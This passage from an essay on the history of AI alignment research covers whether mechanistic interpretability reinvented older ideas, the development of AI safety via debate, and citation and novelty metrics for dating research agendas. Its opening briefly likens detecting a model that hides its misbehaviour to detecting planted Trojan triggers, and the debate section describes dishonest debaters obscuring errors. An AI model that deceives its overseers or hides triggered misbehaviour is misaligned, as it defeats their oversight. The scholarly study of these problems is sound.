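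Another example was deception. Casper argued that finding a model that hides its misbehaviour is almost the same technical problem as finding a Trojan, a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted in a model. In both cases, the model misbehaves only on rare inputs. A reader answered that whether a model is deceiving someone depends partly on its reasoning, and that deceptive behaviour need not look very different from ordinary behaviour.

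A third reader defended reframing in general, arguing that people do not see every consequence of what they already know. Describing a problem in a new way can therefore lead them to a result sooner, and working something out again can teach them a method as well as an answer. Casper agreed that productive reframing exists but saw little benefit from it in this case. Both positions are reasonable, but neither affects how an idea should be dated, because a reframing can be useful without making the idea new.

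The most general reply was that parallel vocabularies are normal in science. With hindsight, anyone can find an earlier version of almost any idea, and groups that use different names for an idea often have slightly different perspectives on it. On this view, a critic alleging reinvention should produce an older paper that made the same points with similar experiments, which Casper had not done for superposition. This is a fair standard for reinvention, but it is too demanding for the milder complaint that researchers had not told readers about relevant work.

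### Can people translate the results both ways?

If two terms mean the same thing, a result stated using one should remain true when restated using the other. A small example shows where this substitution works for "entanglement" and "superposition".

Suppose a network uses two neurons to represent how much a picture looks like a cat, *p*, and how much it looks like a car, *q*. If the neurons have the values *p* + *q* and *p* − *q*, each responds to both concepts. But half their sum is *p* and half their difference is *q*, so a simple change of coordinates separates the concepts perfectly. The neurons are entangled and polysemantic, but there is no superposition.

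Now suppose the same two neurons have to represent three concepts. The network can give each concept its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. To read a concept, it measures how far the activation points in that concept's direction and replaces any negative number with zero. If only the first concept is present, with a value of 1, the measurements are 1, −½ and −½, which become the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are both present, each with a value of 1, the measurements are ½, ½ and −1, which become ½, ½ and 0, so both concepts come out at half their true value. No change of coordinates can fix this, because two numbers cannot hold three independent ones. The scheme works only if the concepts rarely occur together.

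*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* makes the same distinction at a realistic scale. In a model 10,000 neurons wide, a researcher can hope to find coordinates that separate ten features, but no coordinates can separate a million. The post also says that disentanglement research almost always assumes a small number of underlying variables, so many of its methods apply only to the easier case. That may be too sweeping, since the post says it is based on only a shallow look at the disentanglement literature.

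Translation therefore works only from superposition to entanglement. Under Casper's broad definition, every case of superposition is also entanglement, so findings about superposition can be restated as findings about a special kind of entanglement. Methods that assume few variables do not apply to superposition. "Polysemantic" is a much closer match for "entangled" than "superposition" is, and lateral inhibition translates easily.

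Much of the wider agenda is easy to describe in existing terms. A study that finds a linear direction for truth in a model's activations is a probing study, and language-processing researchers could call it that without losing any meaning. The same is true of contrast-consistent search, a 2022 method for finding such a direction from pairs of opposite statements. Casper proposed calling it contrastive probing.

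### Do the two lines make different predictions?

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the idea on networks small enough for the researchers to know every feature. If *x* is the list of features and the matrix *W* squeezes it into fewer dimensions, the network tries to recover *x* by computing

*x*′ = max(0, *W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*),

where *b* is a list of adjustable constants. In one test the network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features often occurred together, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they became rare, it stored more of them and tolerated some interference. A purely linear network kept only the most important features however rare they were.

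This gives superposition its own prediction, that a network stores more features per dimension as the features become rarer. An account that assumes fewer variables than dimensions gives no reason to expect this. Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition "isn't a novel idea" and claimed only that theirs was, as far as they knew, the first unambiguous demonstration of it in neural networks. That priority claim is narrow enough to check. The demonstration was limited to toy networks, and they were unsure how much would carry over to real ones.

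New vocabulary can also split an old concept in two. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, uses Thorpe's example of neurons that represent coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, a network needs sixteen neurons if each combination has its own neuron, eight if each colour and each shape has its own, and four if each combination gets an arbitrary pattern, because four on-off neurons can form sixteen patterns.

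People have called both of the smaller codes "distributed", but a later part of the network can easily pick out everything green from the eight-neuron code and generally can't from the four-neuron one. Olah calls the first strategy composition and the second superposition. He argues that they compete, since a network that leaves room for every combination of its features has less room to store extra ones. Writers who credited distributed representations with both advantages had missed this conflict. Olah said he was not claiming the distinction was new and asked readers for references to earlier versions. Even if someone had drawn it before, the two new terms would still distinguish strategies that "distributed" groups together.

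This test is harder to apply to mechanistic interpretability as a whole because neither community has a single theory, so it has to be applied one claim at a time. The account of induction heads predicts that disrupting one head will impair another that depends on it, and a catalogue of what individual heads attend to makes no such prediction. But a probe for grammar makes the same predictions whichever community trains it.

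### Would each side accept the other's evidence?

People who accept the same experiments as decisive, and worry about the same ways of being misled, are probably in one field. The two groups of language-model researchers clearly meet this test. Critics of early probing studies objected that a classifier can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses, and some studies extracted more from random representations than from trained ones. Language-processing researchers responded with better baselines and with interventions. Critics of sparse autoencoders have since raised the same objection and asked for the same remedy. Both groups also agree that a single neuron is often a poor unit of analysis.

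Researchers who study disentanglement and those who study superposition would only partly agree on what counts as evidence. A disentanglement researcher could accept the toy experiments on superposition, because the true features are known. But a superposition researcher would not accept success on a data set with ten underlying variables as evidence that a method can handle a language model with millions of features. Each would regard the other's results as valid but about a different problem.

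Shared standards of evidence alone don't show that one name replaced another. Chemists and physicists accept much of each other's evidence but work in different fields.

### Does the new name bring new methods?

In vision, the new name marked a real change, because research on circuits addressed a different question from research on saliency maps and needed different techniques. A saliency map explains one decision by highlighting parts of one picture, while a circuit explains how a network's components work together across many pictures.

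In language research, the answer is mixed. Probing, neuron analysis, attention maps and activation patching came first from the older community, which had also taken a regular interest in sparse coding since 2018. The newer community contributed the study of interactions between components, a stronger focus on how a model's abilities develop during training, and a large amount of work on separating polysemantic neurons. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that researchers from the older community now build on circuits too. This suggests that circuits were more than a new name for something those researchers already had.

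The tests are most useful on individual claims. "Mechanistic interpretability" named a new approach in vision research, but in language research it was largely a new name for existing methods, along with some new results. Superposition is a more precise hypothesis within an older subject, so it is not just a new name for entanglement, though Casper was right that the two literatures should have been better connected.

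### How recent surveys describe the origin

Surveys from 2025 mostly repeat the story of a move from vision to language, but simplify it somewhat. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes early work on image models, publication on forums and a clash with language-processing researchers. But it links the older community's rise to advanced transformers and large language models, which makes the two communities look like contemporaries. Saphra and Wiegreffe date the older community's first studies to 2016, when it worked mainly on an earlier kind of network.

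Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also write that both communities shared the goal of AI safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the language-processing researchers broader motives, including curiosity and social responsibility. This difference affects dating because the 2016 papers might count as the first statement of an alignment agenda if the researchers were working on AI safety, but are precursors if they were studying how networks handle grammar.

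The name is also a poor guide to how much work exists. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched a large database of publications for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning". They found only isolated works published from 2010 to 2022, and 23 published in 2024. They warn that such searches miss forum posts and papers on similar research that don't use the term. They also note that many people now class probing as mechanistic, although probing is older than the label.

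In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) prefer to define mechanistic interpretability technically, as research on the mechanisms that let a network generalise. They distinguish it from building models that are easy to understand and from explaining single decisions. Their examples of early work include a 2017 article by Olah and colleagues on feature visualization, which generates images that show what a neuron responds to. They also connect polysemantic neurons to a 1981 paper by Geoffrey Hinton. On the general question of how brains and machines represent information, *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) cites Hermann von Helmholtz's work of 1878.

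Ayonrinde and Jaburi would reserve "mechanistic interpretability" for falsifiable causal explanations of what actually happens inside a model, so that the term again separates one kind of interpretability from the rest. This stricter definition would not necessarily give the agenda a later start date, because some of the older language-processing work also used causal experiments.

### What date does each meaning give?

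| Meaning | Early work that qualifies | Date | Before 2019? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to alter a language model's activations and improve its grammar | 2018 | Yes |
| Broad technical | Studies of single neurons in image networks | By 2009 | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | The Circuits thread | March 2020 | No |
| Broad cultural | Decision trees, which people can read directly | By 1984 | Yes |

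Only the narrow cultural meaning makes the field new under the 2019 cutoff. Some researchers propose an even stricter technical meaning, which requires a complete causal account from input to output. That would exclude most early work in the field, including the report on induction heads, which did not explain how the model recognises the pattern. The field's starting date could then move to well after 2019.

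These dates are for kinds of research, whatever their purpose. Suppose the alignment agenda's central idea is to work out the algorithm a trained network follows by studying its weights and activations. The agenda's four dates are as follows.

| Event | Best date | Evidence | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First precursor | 1993 | Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik extract readable rules from a network's weights | Unknown to 2017 |
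| First statement | November 2019 | Evan Hubinger's forum post on Olah's views about AI safety | 2017 to December 2021 |
| First paper | March 2020 | *Zoom In* | 2017 to December 2021 |
| First team | By March 2020 | OpenAI's interpretability team, which Olah led | 2018 to March 2020 |

Towell and Shavlik started with networks built from rules, so a stricter reader could choose a later precursor. The date ranges for the first statement and first paper start in 2017 because Sharkey and colleagues count the article on feature visualization as early work in the field. A reader who accepts it as the agenda's first paper must also accept it as the first statement. The ranges end in December 2021, when the Anthropic researchers explicitly presented reverse-engineering language models as a way to deal with safety problems.

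Dating the team relies partly on people's recollections. Olah has said that the term was meant to distinguish circuits from other work around 2018, and that the OpenAI team used it to describe its goal. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, also traces the work from Google through OpenAI to Anthropic. A record of when OpenAI set up the team would show whether that was before or after the cutoff.

Three of the four date ranges cross the 2019 line, so we can't say which side of it the agenda falls on for those events, although two of the best dates are after it. The sceptic of 2022 described a large and varied body of research on making models transparent, which is close to the broad technical meaning, and in that sense was right to call the work old. Someone who replied that the circuits agenda began in 2020 would also have been right, but only about that narrower line of work.

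## What can citations show about descent?

A citation is written evidence that an author knew of an earlier work, so a chain of citations looks like a family tree. Several methods use these chains, and some can handle thousands of papers. These methods could help to date agendas, as long as the chains follow ideas and not just people's citation habits.

AI safety via debate is a good test case because it has a clear founding paper, roots outside alignment, and a literature small enough to check by reading. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do.

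### Debate since 2018

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to win arguments. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, one system, Alice, might say Alaska and the other, Bob, might say Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge follows just this one line of argument out of a vast number, because each debater has a reason to attack the other's weakest point. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues left that question to experiments.

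They drew an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Replace the judge with a fast algorithm *H*. In a two-step debate about a question *q*, Alice can win if

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

where *x* is Alice's statement and *y* is Bob's reply. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If longer questions can have more rounds, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Someone judging a single answer without a debate can handle only NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. The paper's one experiment used a program as the judge. It recognised 59.4 per cent of handwritten digits from six random pixels, and 88.9 per cent when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns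 choosing the pixels.

The analogy assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano wrote forum posts about debates OpenAI had held between people, mostly on physics puzzles. A dishonest debater could make a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

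Much of the later theory tries to solve this problem. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step, so under certain assumptions a long computation needs no more human judgements than a short one. But Alice has to produce a complete argument that a person could in principle check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops that requirement. Alice splits a claim into parts, Bob gives each part a probability, and Alice has to find a probability that is wrong.

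Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler procedure with stronger guarantees. Suppose a claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, Alice must be wrong about at least one-sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick one of Alice's supporting papers at random and will find an error with probability

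(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would reverse the result. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses. This rule seems reasonable when each step relies on imprecise human judgement.

Another theory paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), proved a limit on how much of a debate a judge has to read. If a circuit with *s* logic gates can solve a problem, the judge needs at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits of the debate, which is about 23 bits for a million gates. The result again assumes all-powerful debaters.

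Experiments have given more mixed results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about stories that the judge had not read. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent in "consultancy", where a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, debate had no advantage. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on a similar task, with accuracy rising from 48 to 76 per cent for AI judges and from 60 to 88 per cent for human judges.

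In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, and debate did better on all of them. But when judges had the same information as the debaters, they did little or no better with debate than when answering alone. This weakens the case for debate, because a judge of very capable AI may have all the relevant information and still not understand it.

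### Four ways to use reference lists

The simplest way to trace descent is to start with a recent paper, find the earlier works it relies on, and repeat the process with each of them. The result depends heavily on the starting point. Li's paper cites a 1981 article by Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer on "alternating" computers, which switch between checking whether some choice works and whether every choice works. Alice's and Bob's turns follow the same pattern. Irving's paper cites only a textbook, Michael Sipser's *Introduction to the Theory of Computation*, for PSPACE.

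Two works are *co-cited* when a later one cites both. For example, Li, Michael, Kenton and Brown-Cohen (in both 2023 and 2025) cite Irving's paper and Leike's 2018 proposal on reward modelling. Frequent co-citation shows that later authors regard two works as related. It is poor evidence that one work descends from the other, because the later authors may be comparing two separate answers to the same problem.

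*Bibliographic coupling* links two papers that share references, so it can connect them as soon as they appear, whereas co-citation requires later papers that cite both. For example, Brown-Cohen et al. and Michael et al. both released papers in November 2023. Neither paper cites the other, but both cite Irving, Leike and the 2020 forum posts. Shared references suggest a shared background, although two groups can take different ideas from the same papers.

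*Reference publication year spectroscopy* is a way to find the years that a literature cites unusually often. The analyst counts the literature's references by year, compares each year with the median for the five years around it, and reads the works behind the peaks. Historians normally use thousands of references, but the 2023 theory paper is enough to show the method. It has six references from before 2000, two each from 1994 and 1998 and one each from 1992 and 1997. The five-year median is zero for all four years, so 1994 and 1998 are the highest peaks. The 1994 articles deal with computations that contain a black box, which stands for human judgement in the 2023 paper. The 1998 articles show how to check a proof by reading a few bits of it. The closest precursor to debate, a 1997 paper by Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian about two rival provers, makes a smaller peak.

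These peaks can also come too late, because authors often cite a later publication of the same work, as happened with the TAMER framework. The results behind the 1998 peak first appeared at a conference in 1992. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) cites two founding papers on interactive proofs, both from 1985, but gives one the date of its 2019 reprint. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a weaker verifier. Anyone using the method to date an agenda should first replace such dates with the original ones.

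### Main path analysis by hand

Norman Hummon and Patrick Doreian introduced main path analysis in 1989. They first applied it to the research that led to the discovery of DNA's structure, according to *Order in Innovation* (2023). The method is now common. *Understanding Main Path Analysis* (2025) found 663 papers that cite Hummon and Doreian's article, 284 of which mention a main path in their title or abstract.

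The idea is that an important citation lies on many of the routes from old papers to new ones. *Main-path analysis and path-dependent transitions in HistCite(TM)-based historiograms* (2009) compares Hummon and Doreian's three ways of counting, which differ in where routes can start and end. The version below counts only complete routes, from a paper that cites nothing else in the set to one that nothing else in the set cites:

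1. Draw an arrow from each cited paper to each paper that cites it.
2. Count the routes that reach each paper from a starting paper.
3. Count the routes that lead from each paper to the end.
4. Score each link by multiplying the routes that reach the cited paper by the routes that lead on from the citing one.
5. Find the chain of links with the highest total score.

Seven papers are enough to try this on debate. The calculation links two papers only if the later one names the earlier one, which gives 17 links. The starting points are Feige and Kilian's paper and Irving's paper, and the endpoint is Li's.

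| Paper | Routes that reach it | Routes from it to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Feige and Kilian, 1997 | 1 | 6 |
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | 1 | 12 |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023 | 2 | 4 |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | 1 | 4 |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | 4 | 2 |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025 | 9 | 1 |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | 18 | End |

For example, four routes reach Kenton's paper. One comes directly from Irving's, one goes through Michael's, and two go through the 2023 theory paper, which cites both starting points. There are 18 complete routes. The next table gives the score for each link, with cited papers in the rows and citing papers in the columns.

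| | Brown-Cohen, 2023 | Michael, 2023 | Kenton, 2024 | Brown-Cohen, 2025 | Li, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feige and Kilian, 1997 | 4 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Irving, 2018 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Brown-Cohen, 2023 | – | – | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Michael, 2023 | – | – | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Kenton, 2024 | – | – | – | 4 | 4 |
| Brown-Cohen, 2025 | – | – | – | – | 9 |

Two chains tie for the highest total, 4 + 4 + 4 + 9 = 21. One starts with Irving and the other with Feige and Kilian, and both then go through Brown-Cohen's 2023 paper, Kenton's, Brown-Cohen's 2025 paper and Li's. The chain from Irving through Michael's experiments scores 19.

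The result is partly right. Brown-Cohen's 2023 paper does develop Irving's proposal, and Li's paper improves on the 2025 paper. But the tie means we can't tell whether debate began in alignment or in complexity theory, which is what a historian would most like to know. The chain also suggests that the 2025 theory grew out of Kenton's experiments, although its proofs use none of the experimental results. Jonah Brown-Cohen is an author of all four papers after the starting points, so the main path largely follows one researcher's career.

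*Referenced Publication Year Spectroscopy (RPYS) and Algorithmic Historiography* (2016) says that a main path is to be expected when a field takes little from others. Debate does not meet this condition, which is part of the trouble. Alignment agendas often take their central ideas from other fields, so the analyst has to decide which outside papers to include.

Revisions can add citations to later papers. Irving's paper came out in May 2018, but its current version cites the amplification paper that Christiano and colleagues released that October. If two papers cite each other, a route can circle between them forever, so the number of routes has no limit. *Efficient Algorithms for Citation Network Analysis* discusses such loops and fast ways of counting routes in large networks. An analyst can avoid most loops by using the first version of each paper.

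### Links that are missing, and links that mislead

Citation databases generally cover journals, conferences and preprints but not forum posts, and leaving out the posts changes debate's main path. The two 2020 posts by Barnes and Christiano build on Irving's proposal, and Michael, Li and both Brown-Cohen papers in the network cite at least one of them. If we add the two posts as one item, the network has 28 routes, ten of which use the link from Irving to the posts. The best chain goes from Irving through the posts to the 2023 theory paper and scores 40, while the best one from Feige and Kilian scores 30. This breaks the tie, and the main path now includes the posts, which describe the problem that later theorists were trying to solve.

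Formal papers relied on these posts early on. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) cites one of them to explain cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. A database without forum posts would not record where that idea came from.

Some influence leaves no public text. Irving and colleagues wrote that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better, and thanked people for discussions at a Future of Humanity Institute retreat in January 2018. Their acknowledgements record that the conversations happened but not which ideas came out of them. According to a footnote in the 2025 theory paper, its last three authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. All three also co-wrote Li's paper. The network has an arrow from the 2025 paper to Li's, but Li's team also influenced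 the 2025 paper by correcting its theorem.

Other citations reflect little influence, since authors often cite work out of courtesy or to show that a subject is active. Li's paper and the 2025 theory paper each give Michael's, Khan's and Kenton's experiments a sentence or two, and describe all three as tests with AI judges. Michael's judges were all human, so the theorists were probably not relying on the details. If we remove the four links from Michael's and Kenton's papers to these two, the main path runs directly from the 2023 theory paper to the 2025 one and then to Li's. This history is more believable, but we can't tell which links to remove without reading the papers.

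A paper can even be cited for a kind of claim it doesn't support. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives three references for "positive empirical results" on debate, including Buhl (2025), *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Buhl's paper sets out an argument that an AI system trained through debate would be safe, and the research still needed to make that argument convincing, but it reports no experiment.

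The opposite problem occurs when an idea becomes so familiar that nobody cites its source, which Merton called obliteration by incorporation. By 2018 every student of complexity theory learned that PSPACE corresponds to games between two players, so Irving and colleagues could reasonably cite a textbook for it. As a result, their paper appears unconnected to the research behind that result in a citation network.

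### Influenced by, or anticipated by?

An earlier work *influenced* a later one if its ideas reached the later authors, perhaps through other people. It *anticipated* the later one if it contained the same idea, whether or not the later authors knew of it. Only influence can create a line of descent. If two groups reach an idea independently, as may have happened in interpretability, there is no line of descent between their papers.

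A third author who notices that an older paper resembles a newer one can add a citation to it later, and the citation network then shows the older paper as an influence even if it only anticipated the newer one. Irving's reference list contains no research on interactive proofs. Feige and Kilian's paper had entered the debate literature by 2023, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues described it as earlier work on two competing provers. Because of that citation, the main path calculation treats Feige and Kilian's paper as an ancestor of all later work, equal to Irving's.

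The wording around a citation can help separate influence from anticipation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that their model was "inspired by" doubly-efficient interactive proofs, in which both prover and verifier work quickly, and this is direct evidence of influence. In the 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that Chandra's team had studied the same question "with different terminology", which is a statement about anticipation. A historian could label each link in a citation network this way and calculate the main path from the influence links alone. This would take about a day for a few dozen papers, but for thousands, someone would have to trust a program to read the sentences.

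A missing citation is harder to interpret. Irving and colleagues may never have seen Feige and Kilian's paper, or they may have known it and thought citing the textbook result was enough. We could learn which only from their notes or recollections.

### Debate's four dates

Suppose the central idea is that two rivals argue before a weaker judge so that the judge can settle questions it could not answer alone.

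| Event | Best date | Evidence | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First precursor | 1981 | Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer's article | 1976 to 1997 |
| First statement | May 2018 | Irving and colleagues | October 2016 to May 2018 |
| First paper | May 2018 | The same paper | May 2018 |
| First team | By 2020 | OpenAI's physics debates | May 2018 to 2020 |

The precursor dates from the conference versions of the 1981 article at the earliest, and from Feige and Kilian's work at the latest, if readers require two provers and a separate verifier. A definition that included any adversarial argument before a judge would move the date back to the earliest writing about courts, but it would leave out the point that the judge can settle harder questions.

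Irving's paper is both the first statement of debate and the first paper on it. There may be an earlier public statement, but it is unlikely to be older than Christiano's October 2016 post on amplification, since debate came out of work on amplification. The evidence that a team worked on debate comes mainly from the forum posts. OpenAI employed Irving and his co-authors in 2018, but the physics debates are clearer evidence that staff worked on this agenda in particular.

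Debate is therefore older than 2019 if we date it by its precursor, first statement or first paper, but the question is undecided if we date it by its first team. Citation methods helped most with the precursor, because later theorists had searched for it and cited what they found. Main path analysis did not supply any of the dates.

### Studies of the whole field

Roytburg and Miller (2025) carried out a much larger study in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers, from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, for 114 keywords about safety and 102 about ethics. A language model then checked the matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Roytburg and Miller classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched keywords from only one list, and as mixed if it matched both. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics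 papers and 609 mixed ones.

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship rather than citations, regarding citations as a noisy sign of intellectual influence and co-authorship as a more direct sign of collaboration. In a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, they found that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship links joined people in the same group. They tested this result by shuffling the group labels and by rewiring the network at random, and found that it was more than chance would explain.

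The 83 per cent figure is higher than the separate figures for safety (73.5 per cent) and ethics (68.2 per cent), so it can't be an average of the two. The difference presumably comes from how the calculation treats authors with mixed records, who make up 51 per cent of the network. The figure does not mean that 83 per cent of researchers stay on one side.

Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two groups. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure is still 52.9 per cent when the labels are shuffled. Most of this concentration would therefore appear even if the authors were divided at random, so it is weak evidence about safety and ethics specifically. A stronger result is that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent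 in the shuffled network.

The study is of limited use for dating agendas because it starts in 2020, after debate and many other agendas had begun, and leaves out arXiv preprints and forum posts. Two people can also read each other's work for years without writing a paper together. Still, the result suggests where citations are likely to be missing, because researchers who seldom collaborate have fewer chances to hear about each other's work.

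For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Jan Kirchner and colleagues collected arXiv papers and posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, used a language model to represent each text as a list of numbers, and grouped texts with similar numbers. This produced five clusters, including one for the foundations of alignment and one for governance. Since the grouping depends on what the texts contain, a post with no references can be in the same cluster as a paper on the same subject.

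No newer study seems to have put forum posts and papers into a single citation network, though the hyperlinks in posts would make this possible. Comparing texts could also turn up independent rediscoveries, where neither text cites the other. But a historian would still need dates to tell which of two similar texts came first, and other evidence to tell whether the later author had read the earlier one.

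## Can novelty be scored?

Citation networks suggest which earlier works an author drew on, but they don't measure how new the result is. Researchers who study science statistically have proposed several novelty scores, based on which references a paper combines, how later authors cite it, or how closely its text resembles earlier texts. With a reliable score, somebody could check hundreds of alignment papers for novelty without reading them all.

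### Unusual combinations of references

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, started from the idea that new work often joins pieces of knowledge that people seldom put together. They listed every pair of works cited together in each of 17.9 million papers, replaced each work with the journal that published it, and counted how often each pair of journals appeared in a given year.

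Two large journals will often come up together by chance. To allow for this, the team used a computer to shuffle the citations at random, while keeping the number that each paper gave and received. If a pair of journals occurs *O* times in the real data and *E* times on average in the shuffled data, with a standard deviation of *s*, its score is

*z* = (*O* − *E*) / *s*.

Suppose a pair of journals occurs 20 times, and shuffling gives an average of 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Then *z* = −3, so authors combine them much less often than expected by chance. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia*, a conventional partner, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*, an unusual one.

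A paper with 20 references has 190 pairs of references. Uzzi's team used the median score to measure how conventional a paper was overall, and the 10th percentile to see whether it also had some unusual combinations, which score below zero. They then counted how many papers of each kind became "hits", the 5 per cent with the most citations after eight years.

| | Some unusual combinations | No unusual combinations |
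|---|---|---|
| More conventional overall | 9.11% became hits | 5.82% |
| Less conventional overall | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The most successful papers were therefore mostly conventional, with a few unusual combinations. But this is evidence about what people cite, and a paper can attract citations without being new. Uzzi and colleagues also checked the score more directly and found that pairs of journals from the same discipline scored higher than pairs from different disciplines. The score does seem to detect distance between fields, but a paper can cite two distant fields without containing a new idea, or contain one while citing a standard set of references.

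The score could miss that Irving's debate paper joined alignment to complexity theory, because it pairs journals and the textbook the paper cited isn't in one. Alignment authors also cite many arXiv preprints. If arXiv counts as one journal, the score treats two preprints from distant fields the same as two from the same field.

### The disruption index

Lin, Evans and Wu (2022) contrast unusual combinations, which concern how a paper uses earlier research, with disruption, which concerns whether later authors cite the paper in place of that research. To calculate the disruption index, count the later papers that fall into each of these groups:

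- *F* papers cite the paper but none of its references.
- *B* papers cite the paper and at least one of its references.
- *R* papers cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The index is then

(*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*),

which runs from −1 to 1. If *F* = 10, *B* = 70 and *R* = 20, the score is (10 − 70) / 100 = −0.6. Most authors who cite this paper still cite the work it built on, so the index classes it as consolidating that work.

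*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) uses citations from the five years after publication to calculate an index that can distinguish work that replaced its predecessors from work that added to them. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which replaced earlier models, scored 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which used existing theorems to develop a method for calculating electronic structure, scored −0.22. Both papers contained something new and led to Nobel Prizes, so a low score does not mean that a paper lacks novelty.

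Famous references also pull the score toward zero, because *R* appears only in the denominator. Suppose the paper in the example also cites a standard work that 50,000 other later papers cite. With *F* and *B* unchanged, the score moves from −0.6 to about −0.001. Papers on language models usually cite several such works. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) raises a related problem with trends over time. As reference lists grow, a later paper becomes more likely to share at least one reference with any earlier one, so scores can change even if researchers are as inventive as before.

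### Is science becoming less disruptive?

Park and colleagues calculated the index for tens of millions of papers and found that between 1945 and 2010 the average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same while the total number of papers grew. A similar trend in alignment would seem to support the sceptic of 2022, but the dispute over Park's result shows how much the index depends on complete reference lists.

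In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues looked at papers with no references recorded in a database. Their *B* and *R* must be zero, so these papers score *F*/*F* = 1 as soon as anyone cites them. In a database of about 40 million papers, 8.9 million had a perfect score, and 97 per cent of those had no recorded references. A fault in plotting software had hidden perfect scores in Park's charts, but they were still in the calculations. Without these scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

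Holst's team then looked up 100 of these papers and found that 93 had references that the database had missed. Such gaps are more common in older records, so older papers look more disruptive than they were.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), the original team of Park, Leahey and Funk replied that the decline still appeared in their critics' own tests. Using the statistical model that Holst had proposed, they found that disruptiveness fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, roughly the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. They also found that a fifth of Holst's sample was not research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, which cite nothing. Park's database had correct references for 45 of the 48 sampled papers that it shared with Holst's. Some papers, such as Leo Kanner's clinical definition of autism, really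 have no references because there was little to cite.

*Nature* published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, announced that correcting the errors removes almost the entire decline. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, announced that a large decline remains. The critics had softened their title, which now says that faulty data "can partially drive" the decline.

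The two sides' numbers are closer together than their announcements. A fall of 0.082 is statistically clear but much smaller than the falls of 0.36 and 0.48 in the original averages. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 0.082 also allows for other changes in how people cite. Still, they suggest that much of the original fall came from citation habits and record-keeping.

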